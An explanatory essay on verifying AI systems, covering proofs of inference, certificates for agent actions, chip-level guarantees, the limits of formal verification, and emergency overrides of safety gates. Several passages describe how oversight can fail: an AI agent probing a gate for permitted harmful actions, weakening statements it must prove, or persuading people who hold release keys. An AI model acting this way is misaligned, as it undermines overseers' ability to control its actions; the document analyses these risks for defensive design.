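In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype for proving which model wrote a reply. It handles about 110 tokens (word fragments) a second for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The table's figures for Sable come from Solberg, those for FlashProve from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and those for zkLLM, an older system, from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

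| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Proving time | 388 seconds for one run | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens |
| Computing time compared with running the model | No figure given | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |
| Size of the proof | 0.18 MB | 141 MB | 19 MB |
| Time to check it | 2.4 seconds | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
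| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

The ratios for Sable and FlashProve have different baselines. Sable's ratio would be about 90 against faster standard software. At public GPU prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, or roughly $16 per million tokens.

These proofs take too long to generate for a gate on every reply. Solberg's software processes the 4,096 tokens in less than two seconds, but a gate that waited for the proof would add about a minute and a half, plus the time to check it. The proofs are still practical for audits. Suppose a provider publishes commitments to all its replies, and a regulator then picks 300 at random and demands proofs. If the provider used the wrong model for 1 percent of replies, the audit would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. This would give the regulator strong evidence about the running system, but it would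 not block the bad replies.

The proofs also apply to a slightly different model from the one companies normally serve. AI models usually calculate with rounded decimals, and the result can depend on the order of the operations, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated by ordinary software with Llama 4 Maverick matched the whole-number version's preferred token at every position. A provider who wants exact proofs therefore has to serve the whole-number version, and safety tests of the original may not fully apply to it.

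FlashProve has its own gap between proof and program. Its designers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound and wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, but the prover and the fast verifier have no such proof. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and its main benchmark checked only one generated token per request.

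Song's FlashProve-Next, an independent project despite its name, lets providers keep their ordinary software. It checks randomly chosen pieces of the computation and allows for rounding. By default, it aims only to detect cheating on half or more of the committed computation, so a provider could skip almost half on every reply and still pass. If half the pieces are bad, 105 samples miss all of them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so a provider who tried 2⁶⁴ times would still almost certainly fail. Detecting cheating on 10 percent of the computation with similar confidence takes 691 samples, and proving takes about 6.6 times as long. A limit of half is reasonable for catching a provider who swaps in a cheaper model, but far too loose for a rule that a single bad action could break.

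### A correct computation can give a harmful answer

A proof of computation shows that a model produced an answer, and it is equally valid if the answer explains how to build a weapon. According to Infobae, one possible use of FlashProve is to support regulators who allow only approved models to answer the public. A regulator could enforce that rule with such proofs, but would still need tests and judgement to decide which models to approve.

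A proof of computation supports a safety claim only if the computation checks something relevant to safety. For example, a provider could prove that a filter accepted an answer, but the filter might have been wrong. If the computation were a proof checker, the result would be much stronger, because a customer could learn that a valid safety proof exists without seeing it.

### Certificates for an agent's actions

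In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes proving directly that an agent's action obeys a formal rule. A program first translates the rule into arithmetic in which zero means "true". The statement *t* = *t′* becomes (*t* − *t′*)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

Suppose an agent may pay an amount *a* only if it equals the invoice *i* and the supplier *s* is number 3 or number 7. The rule becomes

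(*a* − *i*)² + (*s* − 3)²(*s* − 7)² = 0.

Squares can't be negative, so the sum is zero only if both conditions hold. If the agent pays 900 euros to supplier 3 for a 900-euro invoice, the sum is 0. If it tries to pay 950, the sum is 2,500, and the agent can't produce a valid certificate except by an extremely unlikely accident.

The bank checks the certificate before it makes the payment, so this would be a binding proof. The agent doesn't have to show the bank the invoice, which is an advantage over the Lean proofs that the Airlock checks. But the rule must then require evidence that the invoice is genuine, such as the supplier's digital signature. Otherwise the agent could invent an invoice. Gabbay hasn't measured how much computing this takes. He also points out that a certificate can't show that the translation into arithmetic was correct.

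Other certificates use signed records instead of proofs of computation. In a design by Rhodes and Kang of the company AlphaBitCore, a gateway signs each decision to allow or block an action, and a recorder keeps a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A validator then checks that every recorded effect had permission, that blocked actions had no recorded effects, and that someone could replay the run from the log. If all the checks pass, the validator issues a certificate. In a small prototype, this added about 2.7 milliseconds to a simple task. The certificate comes too late to stop the actions it covers, but a company can require it before the agent's next task. The certificate is reliable only if every action reaches the log and nobody steals the signing keys.

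A person's approval can also become attached to the wrong action. An agent can write the same command in many ways, or change its target after someone has approved it. *CAVA* (Wang, 2026) translates each action into a standard form and ties the approval to a hash of that form. If the agent changes the target, the hash changes and the approval no longer applies. Signatures are optional, and an unsigned hash doesn't show who created it.

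### Chips that enforce rules

In Russell's proposal, the chip itself would block software that has not been proved. In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed a more adaptable design, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. An additional "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant enclosure would monitor how an AI chip is used and enforce rules on it. Its software would be open to inspection, and the rules could change without new hardware.

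Such a processor would be best at enforcing rules about things it can measure. Suppose a licence allows a company to use at most 10²⁵ operations to train a model. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10,000 chips reach the limit after about 11.6 days. The guarantee processors could share their counts and stop the run then. They could also refuse model files whose hash isn't on an approved list. But they couldn't determine from the weights whether a model is dangerous, so a chip could much more realistically enforce a limit on the size of training runs than a ban on dangerous models.

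Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are still a design, and engineers have yet to build and stress-test much of the technology. The enclosure would have to withstand tampering by an operator who has the chip in his own building. Chips already in data centres would need separate monitoring devices or inspections.

### The Chip Security Act

American legislation in late 2026 is much less ambitious. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026, the last of the congressional leaders whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

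The Act would require a way to verify whether exported chips have gone somewhere they shouldn't. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, written assurances from companies and location signals from the chips as the options. The version a House committee approved 42–0 in March doesn't require makers to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports that the text has changed little in the final negotiations. A chip in an approved data centre could therefore satisfy the Act no matter what software it runs.

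Even location tracking has been controversial. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says representatives of NVIDIA, an association member, told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment.

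In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, criticises the bill's March text for allowing "periodic" inspections, since an operator who knows when inspectors will come can move chips beforehand. The text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the law takes effect to impose the requirement, so if Congress passes the bill this month, exporters may not have to comply until late 2027.

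## When the proof is valid but the system is still unsafe

A pain pump may still harm a patient for whom 10 units an hour is too much, even if its attestation report matches, nobody can bypass the gate on its motor, and the overdose proof is valid. Premise 5 requires that what a proof establishes is close enough to what people want to protect, and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s about how often this is true.

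### Smith's argument

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who met to assess the threat didn't believe it, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which the system's designers hadn't considered.

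Smith argued that proving the station's software correct would probably not have prevented the false alarm. Designers start with a model of the world, which leaves out most of what exists. They write both the program and its specification in terms of that model, and the proof shows that any system that follows the program satisfies the specification. If the model contains missiles but no moon, the program can satisfy its specification and the moon will still set off the alarm. The proof does not relate the model to the world. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call such results "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

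The specification can also differ from what its writer intended. Suppose the specification for a program that factors a number C requires it to return numbers A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes a valid proof that her program does this, but when she runs it on 14, it returns 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. She adds a requirement that neither number be 1 and writes a valid proof for the new version, which returns −1 and −14.

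A longer specification doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Smith imagines ordering a refrigerator under a contract that specifies its temperature, power consumption, cost and volume. The contract doesn't rule out a refrigerator that flings projectiles when someone opens the door. It also excludes good refrigerators, because even a good one would exceed the temperature limit if a customer ran a toaster inside it. People reading a contract can use common sense to fill such gaps, but a proof checker can't.

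Smith still thought proofs were useful, because trying to construct one forces designers to state their model explicitly, and they often find mistakes in the process. His argument shows that evidence for a model has to come from outside the proof, such as from measurements or experience in use, not that any particular model is wrong. Simulations can't provide this evidence because they run on a model too. Runtime monitors, which Smith's account of proof doesn't include, now continuously compare some models with the world, but they may detect a difference too late, as happened with the car on the wet road.

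### VIPER, the chip sold as proved

VIPER was a microprocessor for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, kept its design unusually simple so that mathematicians could analyse it. In 1988 a defence minister expected VIPER to be used in critical military equipment from the early 1990s, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1988). Advertisements offered a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it".

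RSRE had described the chip at four levels. The top level states what each instruction does to the memory and registers. The "major-state" level divides each instruction into steps, the block level describes components such as the arithmetic unit, and the lowest level consists of logic gates. To prove the design correct, someone had to show that the gates do what the top level states. RSRE hired Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge to work on the upper levels.

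| Levels compared | What the researchers did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Top and major-state | A machine-checked proof with more than a million steps | Any analysis of the arithmetic |
| Top and block | Cohn derived the effect of every instruction at the block level | A proof that these effects match the top level |
| Block and gates | RSRE simulated more than 6,000 test patterns | A proof that the patterns cover every case |

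In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn objected to how the VIPER microprocessor was advertised. She argued that logic applies to descriptions, so nobody can prove anything about a physical chip or its designers' intentions. While working on VIPER, she found errors in the top-level and major-state descriptions that weren't in the chips, whose manufacturers seem to have worked from different documents. She also accidentally swapped the names of two lines while translating a block diagram into logic. She derived plausible results from the wrong description and discovered the mistake only later, through an unsystematic inspection.

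The top-level specification also didn't cover resetting the chip or the feature that stops it when the memory fails to respond. In a review commissioned by NASA, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) found that nothing in the specification connected the chip's "add" instruction with the addition of positive and negative whole numbers. A programmer therefore couldn't have used the specification to prove that a program adds two numbers correctly.

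In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) thought the controversy involved a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". For Cohn, a proof was a complete series of valid steps in an explicit logic, relating one description to another. Brock and Hunt wanted such proofs at every level down to the gates, and said that without them the claims of formal verification were "unfounded". VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, conceded in a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report that the proof was incomplete, but he was confident in the design because of careful informal argument, simulation and tests of real chips.

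The Ministry of Defence took a similar view. In Hansard (1991), a minister mentions "debate among theoreticians" but says that the ministry had verified VIPER by the best methods available and that nobody had found an error in the design. He adds that none of the ministry's own safety-critical systems used it. A later exchange in Hansard shows that Charter Technologies, the company whose brochure Cohn quoted, was in liquidation by that June.

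VIPER is an example of false confidence because its sellers promised more than anyone had proved, but there is no evidence that the chip was unsafe. A gate would have exposed part of the problem immediately, because a proof checker would have rejected a proof with two of its three links missing. But it would not have detected that the specification omitted resets.

### Where the bugs are in verified software

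Later projects completed their proofs, so researchers could study what still went wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several computers cooperate, for example to keep copies of the same data. Testing and code review revealed 16 bugs, many serious enough to crash servers or return wrong results.

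None of the 16 bugs was in the proved protocols, although the team spent more than eight months looking there. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes the study's finding that the bugs lay where verified components met everything else. Some were in the specifications, some in supporting tools, and others in the "shim layer", the ordinary code that connects a proved protocol to the network and the operating system. The proofs had worked very well for the parts they covered, but a server crash probably matters just as much to a customer when the fault is in another part.

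A 2026 dispute over cryptographic software produced similar evidence. The company Cryspen maintains libcrux, a library with many formally verified modules. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 faults in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The remaining four faults were in the specifications and proofs.

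*We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, explains three of these four. One concerns a function that expands a compressed number *y* back to roughly its original size. It should multiply *y* by 3,329, divide by 2ᵈ, where *d* is the number of bits in *y*, and round to the nearest whole number. Programmers usually round by adding half the divisor, here 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing and then dropping the remainder. The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down and belongs in the reverse operation. If *d* is 1 and *y* is 0, the specification gives 1,664/2 = 832 rather than 0.

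Libcrux's code was correct but its specification was wrong, so no valid proof could have shown that the two matched. The mistake survived for 18 months because the build system accepted the relevant module without checking its proof. A second specification left out a conversion and so added two quantities in different representations, like adding Celsius to Fahrenheit, though the code was again correct. The third fault was a supposed theorem that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit into a single bit. Cryspen's documentation listed that module as fully verified, but the build system skipped slow proofs by default, including this one.

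The fourth fault was in the model. Symbolic Software (2026) reports that libcrux's formal description of some processor instructions was wrong. The proofs assumed this description was correct, so they could be logically valid and still not apply to any real processor.

Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, defended the company's approach in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, writing that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software disputed this claim the same day. Bhargavan also described nine years of experience with HACL\*, an older library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of code from verified sources and twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified code that came with it. This fits the pattern that Fonseca and colleagues found, and suggests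 that the verified parts were more reliable.

Programs proved in Lean have had problems too. The compression program lean-zip has a theorem that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original data, if the data is under a gigabyte. In April 2026, a tester used an AI agent to run it more than 105 million times with unusual inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a way to make the program stop working and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. A comment under *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026) quotes the tester's conclusion that both problems lay outside what the proofs covered.

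The most worrying report concerned the checker. On 25 July 2026, someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous mathematical problem. According to Openwall (2026), Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every proof, accepted it. So did Nanoda, an independent checker, although a second checker is normally a good precaution. Three days later another programmer traced the error to a bug in the kernel. In the meantime, a gate that relied on this kernel could have let through an action with a forged proof.

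| Cause | Example | Would a gate that checks every proof have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The wrong constant and missing conversion in libcrux | Yes, because the correct code doesn't match |
| Specification | No theorem ruled out the failure the agent triggered in lean-zip | No |
| Model | The wrong description of processor instructions in libcrux | No, because the checker takes it as given |
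| Unverified surroundings | Nine faults in Cryspen's libraries, and the bug in Lean's runtime | No |
| Checker | The bug in Lean's kernel | No |
| A proof that nobody ran | The theorem about 12-bit numbers | Yes |

### The objection that nobody can specify harm

A compression program has a fairly clear purpose. Critics of guaranteed safe AI, the approach of Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, doubt that anyone can define harm in the open world as clearly. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, for instance, engineers had formally checked its software for internal errors but had not proved that it would land safely. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

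For the harms that worry people most about AI, the models that a proof would need hardly exist. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, engineers would have to predict what it does inside a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation of a whole cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium that scientists had stripped down to its essentials. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, all more complicated, and a virus may take years to do its damage. Engineers would also need detailed measurements of the body as a starting point. Misinformation may be harder still, because a genuine photograph can mislead people with the wrong caption.

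Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, criticises formal verification on different grounds. She argues that safety is a property of a whole organisation, including its managers, maintenance staff and regulators, and can't be judged from the software alone. In a column that egdaylight quotes, she writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. The 737 MAX is a good example. If she is right, proving that software meets its requirements addresses a rare cause of accidents. However, verification may be partly why that cause is rare, and an attacker can exploit errors that would almost never cause an accident by chance.

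Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare the instructions people give an AI to a contract. Contracts are always incomplete because the parties can't foresee everything, and courts and social norms supply the missing terms. Ciliberto and colleagues cite them to argue that enforcement can't repair an agreement with the wrong terms. Under the travel contract, for example, the agent could book three highly rated hotels in three different countries. A human travel agent who did this would be in trouble even if the written contract allowed it, but the Airlock would accept the bookings.

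AI has made proofs much easier to produce since critics first raised these objections, but it hasn't improved the reliability of specifications as much. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI had to translate into Lean the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The AI made *x* a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition never applied and the false statement became provable. The safety condition that passed every check in the containment experiment was empty in the same way. In another study Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5 percent of an AI agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5 percent faithfully expressed the original mathematics.

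### Replies from the defenders

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI first reply that a model can allow for a wide range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen. A proof covers everything the model allows, so the model only has to allow whatever really happens. The pump's proof holds for any pattern of button presses, so it doesn't need a theory of why patients press the button. This answers part of Smith's argument well, since leaving out a detail is harmless if the proof holds whatever that detail turns out to be.

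A cautious model might even have helped at Thule. If the designers had assumed that a radar echo could come from anything, they wouldn't have needed to think of the moon, but they also couldn't have proved that an alarm means an attack. The model would have shown that the radar alone can't justify a launch, which is useful to know, but it wouldn't have produced a working alarm. The car that always assumes a wet road loses some usefulness in the same way.

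The defenders also say that critics often attack a broader claim than the one they are making. Tegmark and Omohundro gave the example of DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving this doesn't require simulating a human body. Engineers could give the machine a list of dangerous sequences and prove that it never produces a strand containing any stretch of 50 letters from the list. A customer could still order a dangerous sequence in pieces of 40 letters and join them together, or design a new pathogen that isn't on the list. The proof is still useful, but it shows only that the machine never makes a listed stretch.

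Finally, a guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. This allows for chance events, but the limit still depends on the model. If *p* is the highest probability of harm when the model holds, and *m* is the probability that something happens that the model doesn't allow, then the total probability of harm is at most *p* + *m*. ARIA's sample specification set *p* at 1 in 10,000. If *m* is 1 percent, the limit on the total risk is 1.01 percent, about 100 times *p*.

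Engineers can reduce *m* by testing the model, but to show with 95 percent confidence that *m* is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trials with no deviations, under conditions that resemble future use. That is realistic for a pump's motor, but not for a new kind of AI system that is changing the society in which it is used.

These replies are enough to defend premise 5 for some rules, such as limits on doses, payments or access to memory, but not for the rule "do no harm".

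### Whether enforcing a flawed proof makes things worse

Even a proof of a narrow rule may contain an undiscovered mistake. A gate can only block actions, so if nothing else changes, enforcing a flawed proof does no more harm than keeping it as a document, except when the gate wrongly blocks an action. The argument that binding makes a flawed proof more dangerous therefore depends on people or AI systems behaving differently because of the gate.

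People may rely too much on a valid proof. Suppose a company's AI agent makes 1,000 payments a month, 10 of them harmful, and a gate with a flawed rule stops nine of the 10. The company is impressed, dismisses the employee who reviewed large payments, and lets the agent make 20,000 payments a month. If the proportions stay the same, 20 harmful payments now get through each month, twice as many as before the gate. Cohn warned of this kind of effect when she said that the word "verified" must not create a "false sense of security" about dangerous systems.

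An AI agent may also look for the flaw. If a gate wrongly permits 1 in 100 kinds of harmful action, an agent that causes harm only by accident will rarely get past it. But an agent that tries 300 different kinds at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that the gate permits. A gate that explains its refusals, as the Airlock does, makes the search easier. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an AI rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it must prove. The Airlock prevents this by deriving the statement itself, but the agent can still exploit anything the contract or the tool's model leaves out. A filed proof doesn't create this incentive, because the agent gains nothing by satisfying it.

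One argument that binding does less harm is that filed proofs create false confidence too. Sellers advertised VIPER as proved although no gate was in place, and libcrux's documentation listed a module as verified when nobody was running its proof. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, software that produces cryptographic proofs of computation. After someone found a bug, Gunton (2026) had to explain in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties, but only for certain parts. Readers can easily miss such limits in an announcement, whereas with a gate somebody must at least state exactly what it checks.

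A gate can also reveal mistakes sooner. If Cryspen had been unable to release libcrux until every proof passed, the wrong constant would have blocked the first release, because the code and the specification disagreed. The developers would have found the error in August 2024, before an outside critic reported it in February 2026. Smith made the related point that people often learn how good their model is only when they act on it, provided they can sense the result, revise the model and recover from small mistakes.

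However, people notice a gate that is too strict sooner than one that is too lax. If the rule is too strict, somebody can't do their work and complains, usually within days. A rule that is too lax lets harmful actions through without any sign of trouble, and the people who benefit have no reason to report them. Someone has to look for these mistakes deliberately, for example by attacking the gate, as Tether's developers did, or by reviewing a sample of the actions it has approved.

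No published study compares the harm from flawed proofs that companies enforced with the harm from flawed proofs that they only filed. The argument for binding is stronger where the company keeps its other safeguards, searches for lax rules and can survive the first failure. A gate on the pump's motor would probably reduce harm even if its rule had a gap, as long as nurses kept watching the patients. At Thule, operating the system exposed the flaw in its model, and the flaw did no damage because officers could disbelieve the alarm. If the same system had launched missiles automatically, its designers would have discovered the problem with the moon just as quickly, but too late to prevent a launch.

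## Refusals, emergency overrides and authority to change the rules

According to premise 6, blocking an unproved action does less harm than allowing it, and someone with proper authority can change the rule. A gate that required proof of an attack before launching missiles would rightly have blocked any launch that Thule's radar might have triggered. But if a gate withholds an antidote because nobody has proved the dose safe, the patient may die. Whether blocking does less harm depends largely on what happens after a refusal.

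### When stopping is safe

Blocking an AI agent's payment usually does little harm, because a person can review the invoice the next morning. Most commercial gates for AI agents control actions like this. But a payment can be urgent if a pharmacy won't ship a drug until it arrives.

An aircraft in flight cannot safely do nothing. A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but its fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, as designed, but three of them melted down after the tsunami cut off the power for cooling.

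Russell proposed in July 2023 requiring every AI provider to include an effective way to terminate a system and all its copies, and to use it if the provider detected, for example, that the system was copying itself. A provider could stop a chatbot with little disruption to most users. But if an AI system controlled a power grid, the provider would first have to show that the grid could run without it.

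### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth when its flight-control computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder command followed. At least 119 of the 315 people on board suffered injuries, 12 of them serious, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report.

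Three units on the aircraft measured the angle at which it met the oncoming air. The computers normally averaged the readings from the first two. If one of these readings differed clearly from the other two, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead. On this flight, one unit sent brief false readings, probably because it labelled one measurement as another. This method worked for a single false reading, but it failed when another came 1.2 seconds after the first. The computers then lowered the nose as if it had risen dangerously high.

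This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours. Design reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations had all missed the flaw. The flaw was also acceptable under the certification rules, which allow a rare fault if its likely effects are less than catastrophic.

Engineers might have found the flaw by trying to prove that false data from one unit can never make the computers push the nose down. The proof would have failed if the model allowed that unit to send any value at any time. Airbus later redesigned the method to meet essentially this requirement, as ATSB (2011) describes in a separate safety notice. But the original designers hadn't fully considered frequent false readings, so they might have left those readings out of a model too.

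When a system can't stop, blocking a command is as risky as intervening without one. The computers on flight 72 did harm by taking an action nobody had requested, and a gate could do similar harm by refusing a pilot's attempt to avoid another aircraft.

### Comparing wrongful refusals with wrongful permissions

Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful. The gate blocks a share *d* of the harmful requests and, by mistake, a share *f* of the harmless ones. Let *H* be the harm done by a harmful action that goes ahead, and *R* the harm done by refusing a harmless one. The gate reduces the expected harm if

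*pdH* > (1 − *p*)*fR*.

All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Payments by an AI agent | Commands to an aircraft in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (*p*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Harmful requests blocked (*d*) | 95 percent | 95 percent |
| Harmless requests blocked (*f*) | 2 percent | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harm from a wrongful permission (*H*) | $10,000 | 100 units |
| Harm from a wrongful refusal (*R*) | $20 | 20 units |
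| Harm prevented per million requests | $9.5 million | 95 units |
| Harm caused per million requests | $0.4 million | 200 units |

The aircraft's gate refuses harmless requests 2,000 times less often than the payment gate, but it does more harm than good. If a fallback controller reduced the harm of each wrongful refusal from 20 units to 5, the gate would cause 50 units of harm and prevent 95. For systems that can't stop, a better fallback may therefore be more useful than a more accurate gate. The payment gate would do more good than harm until it blocked almost half of all harmless payments, but the company would probably switch it off long before then.

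If *H* is large enough, almost any number of refusals seems worthwhile. Tegmark and Omohundro make a similar argument when they ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, given a world economy of about $105 trillion a year. The argument is reasonable for an action that could really cause a catastrophe, but anyone can defend any refusal by assuming a large enough *H*. The comparison also adds together harms to different people. For example, a strict limit on a pain pump may protect the hospital from lawsuits but leave patients in pain.

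### The emergency exception in nuclear licences

American reactor operators once had no legal way to depart from their technical specifications, the operating limits in a plant's licence. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators needed to shut off tanks of emergency cooling water so that nitrogen from the tanks would not enter the reactor core. The specifications prohibited this at the cooling system's pressure at the time, because nobody had foreseen the need. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes to Permit Utilities to Take Certain Emergency Actions* (1982) gives this example and notes that operators were understandably reluctant to violate their licences.

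The Commission adopted an exception in 1983, known as 10 CFR 50.54(x). It allows a reasonable action that breaks a licence condition or technical specification if three further conditions hold:

- There is an emergency.
- The action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety.
- No permitted action that would protect the public adequately is immediately apparent.

A licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. If more senior managers are available, the decision passes to them. They need neither an operator's licence nor a licensed operator's agreement, according to draft guidance in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008). US federal regulations, published online as the eCFR, require the company to notify the Commission as soon as practical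 and always within an hour.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided not to require its own consent for departures because there might be no time to get it, its on-site staff might not be qualified to give it, and requiring it would shift responsibility for safety away from the operator. The Commission planned to review each departure afterwards and take enforcement action only if the operator had acted unreasonably in the circumstances. It also admitted that the proposal gave little guidance on which situations would qualify.

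In 1988 Charles Young, a private citizen from Illinois, petitioned the Commission to abolish the exception. He also cited the accident at Three Mile Island, where operators had reduced the automatic flow of emergency cooling water. Young cited three official investigations as evidence that the reactor would have escaped severe damage if the operators had not reduced the flow.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Charles Young; Denial of Petition for Rulemaking* (1991) replied that an accident can unfold in ways the procedure writers never imagined. It pointed to similar exceptions that let ships' captains and pilots break rules to avoid immediate danger. All seven comment letters opposed Young's petition, but one came from a law firm representing five nuclear operators, which had an obvious interest in keeping their discretion.

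Young and the Commission were both right about Three Mile Island. The operators overrode a protection they should have left alone, and the rules prohibited them from shutting off the tanks when they needed to. Abolishing the legal exception wouldn't have prevented the override, which happened before the exception existed. A gate on the cooling water might have prevented it, but a gate that enforced every specification would also have stopped the operators from shutting off the tanks.

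eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, in a version current in July 2026, contains the same exception in a newer set of reactor rules.

### An exception inside the gate

Commenters on Young's petition mentioned approved emergency procedures in which reactor operators defeat interlocks or take manual control of automatic systems. Legal permission for these actions wouldn't help if a gate blocked them, so a binding proof needs an exception built into the gate.

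Suppose that a patient has become so used to a drug that 10 units an hour no longer control the pain. The pump's maker could provide an emergency release:

1. A doctor and a nurse each sign a request for up to 4 extra units, using separate digital keys.
2. The gate checks both signatures and raises the hourly limit by that amount.
3. The pump reports the release to the hospital's safety officer immediately.
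4. After an hour, the limit returns to 10 without anyone having to reset it.

Before each dose, the gate still adds up everything the patient has received in the past hour, and no signature can switch it off. Engineers can therefore prove that the pump never gives more than 14 units in any hour, and that it exceeds 10 only if a release with two valid signatures is in force. This theorem is weaker than the old one, but it is still binding.

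The gate can't determine whether there is an emergency or whether the extra dose is reasonable. Somebody has to judge both afterwards, as with the reactor operators. If a hospital expects one release a month and gets 40, either its staff are misusing the release or the limit is too low.

The 14-unit limit works because doctors know roughly how much a patient might need. At Three Mile Island, nobody had foreseen the necessary action, so nobody could have set a sensible limit on it. For systems like that plant's, engineers must either let people override the gate completely or accept that it will sometimes block the right action.

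People who fear a refusal more than misuse may also secretly weaken the gate. Tegmark and Omohundro repeat a claim that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years. The Air Force has denied this. If the claim is true, the lock would not have stopped anyone who knew the code.

An AI agent shouldn't hold a release key, because its own judgement would then decide when the rule applied to it. It could still try to persuade the people who do hold keys. Requiring two signatures makes that less likely to work, especially if the second signer gets the facts from a source other than the agent.

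### Proofs that need repair

A gate can also refuse a correct program that nobody has changed. Around 2019, Quentin Ochem of AdaCore, a company that sells programming and verification tools, proved that some code for moving data safely between areas of memory was correct. Ochem (2026) explains in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* that the code is still correct, but the latest version of the prover can no longer prove it. The prover searches for proofs using rules of thumb that change between versions, which makes some proofs easier to find and others harder.

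Ochem knew how to repair the proof by adding hints to the code, but he expected this to take several days and put it off for years. In 2026 he gave the job to an AI agent, which finished in about an hour with a few suggestions from him. Running the prover took most of that time. The agent then reduced the time limit for the prover's searches from 600 seconds to 120. This is one case, reported by a company that sells the tools, and the code already contained most of the reasoning, but it suggests that AI can greatly reduce the work of maintaining proofs.

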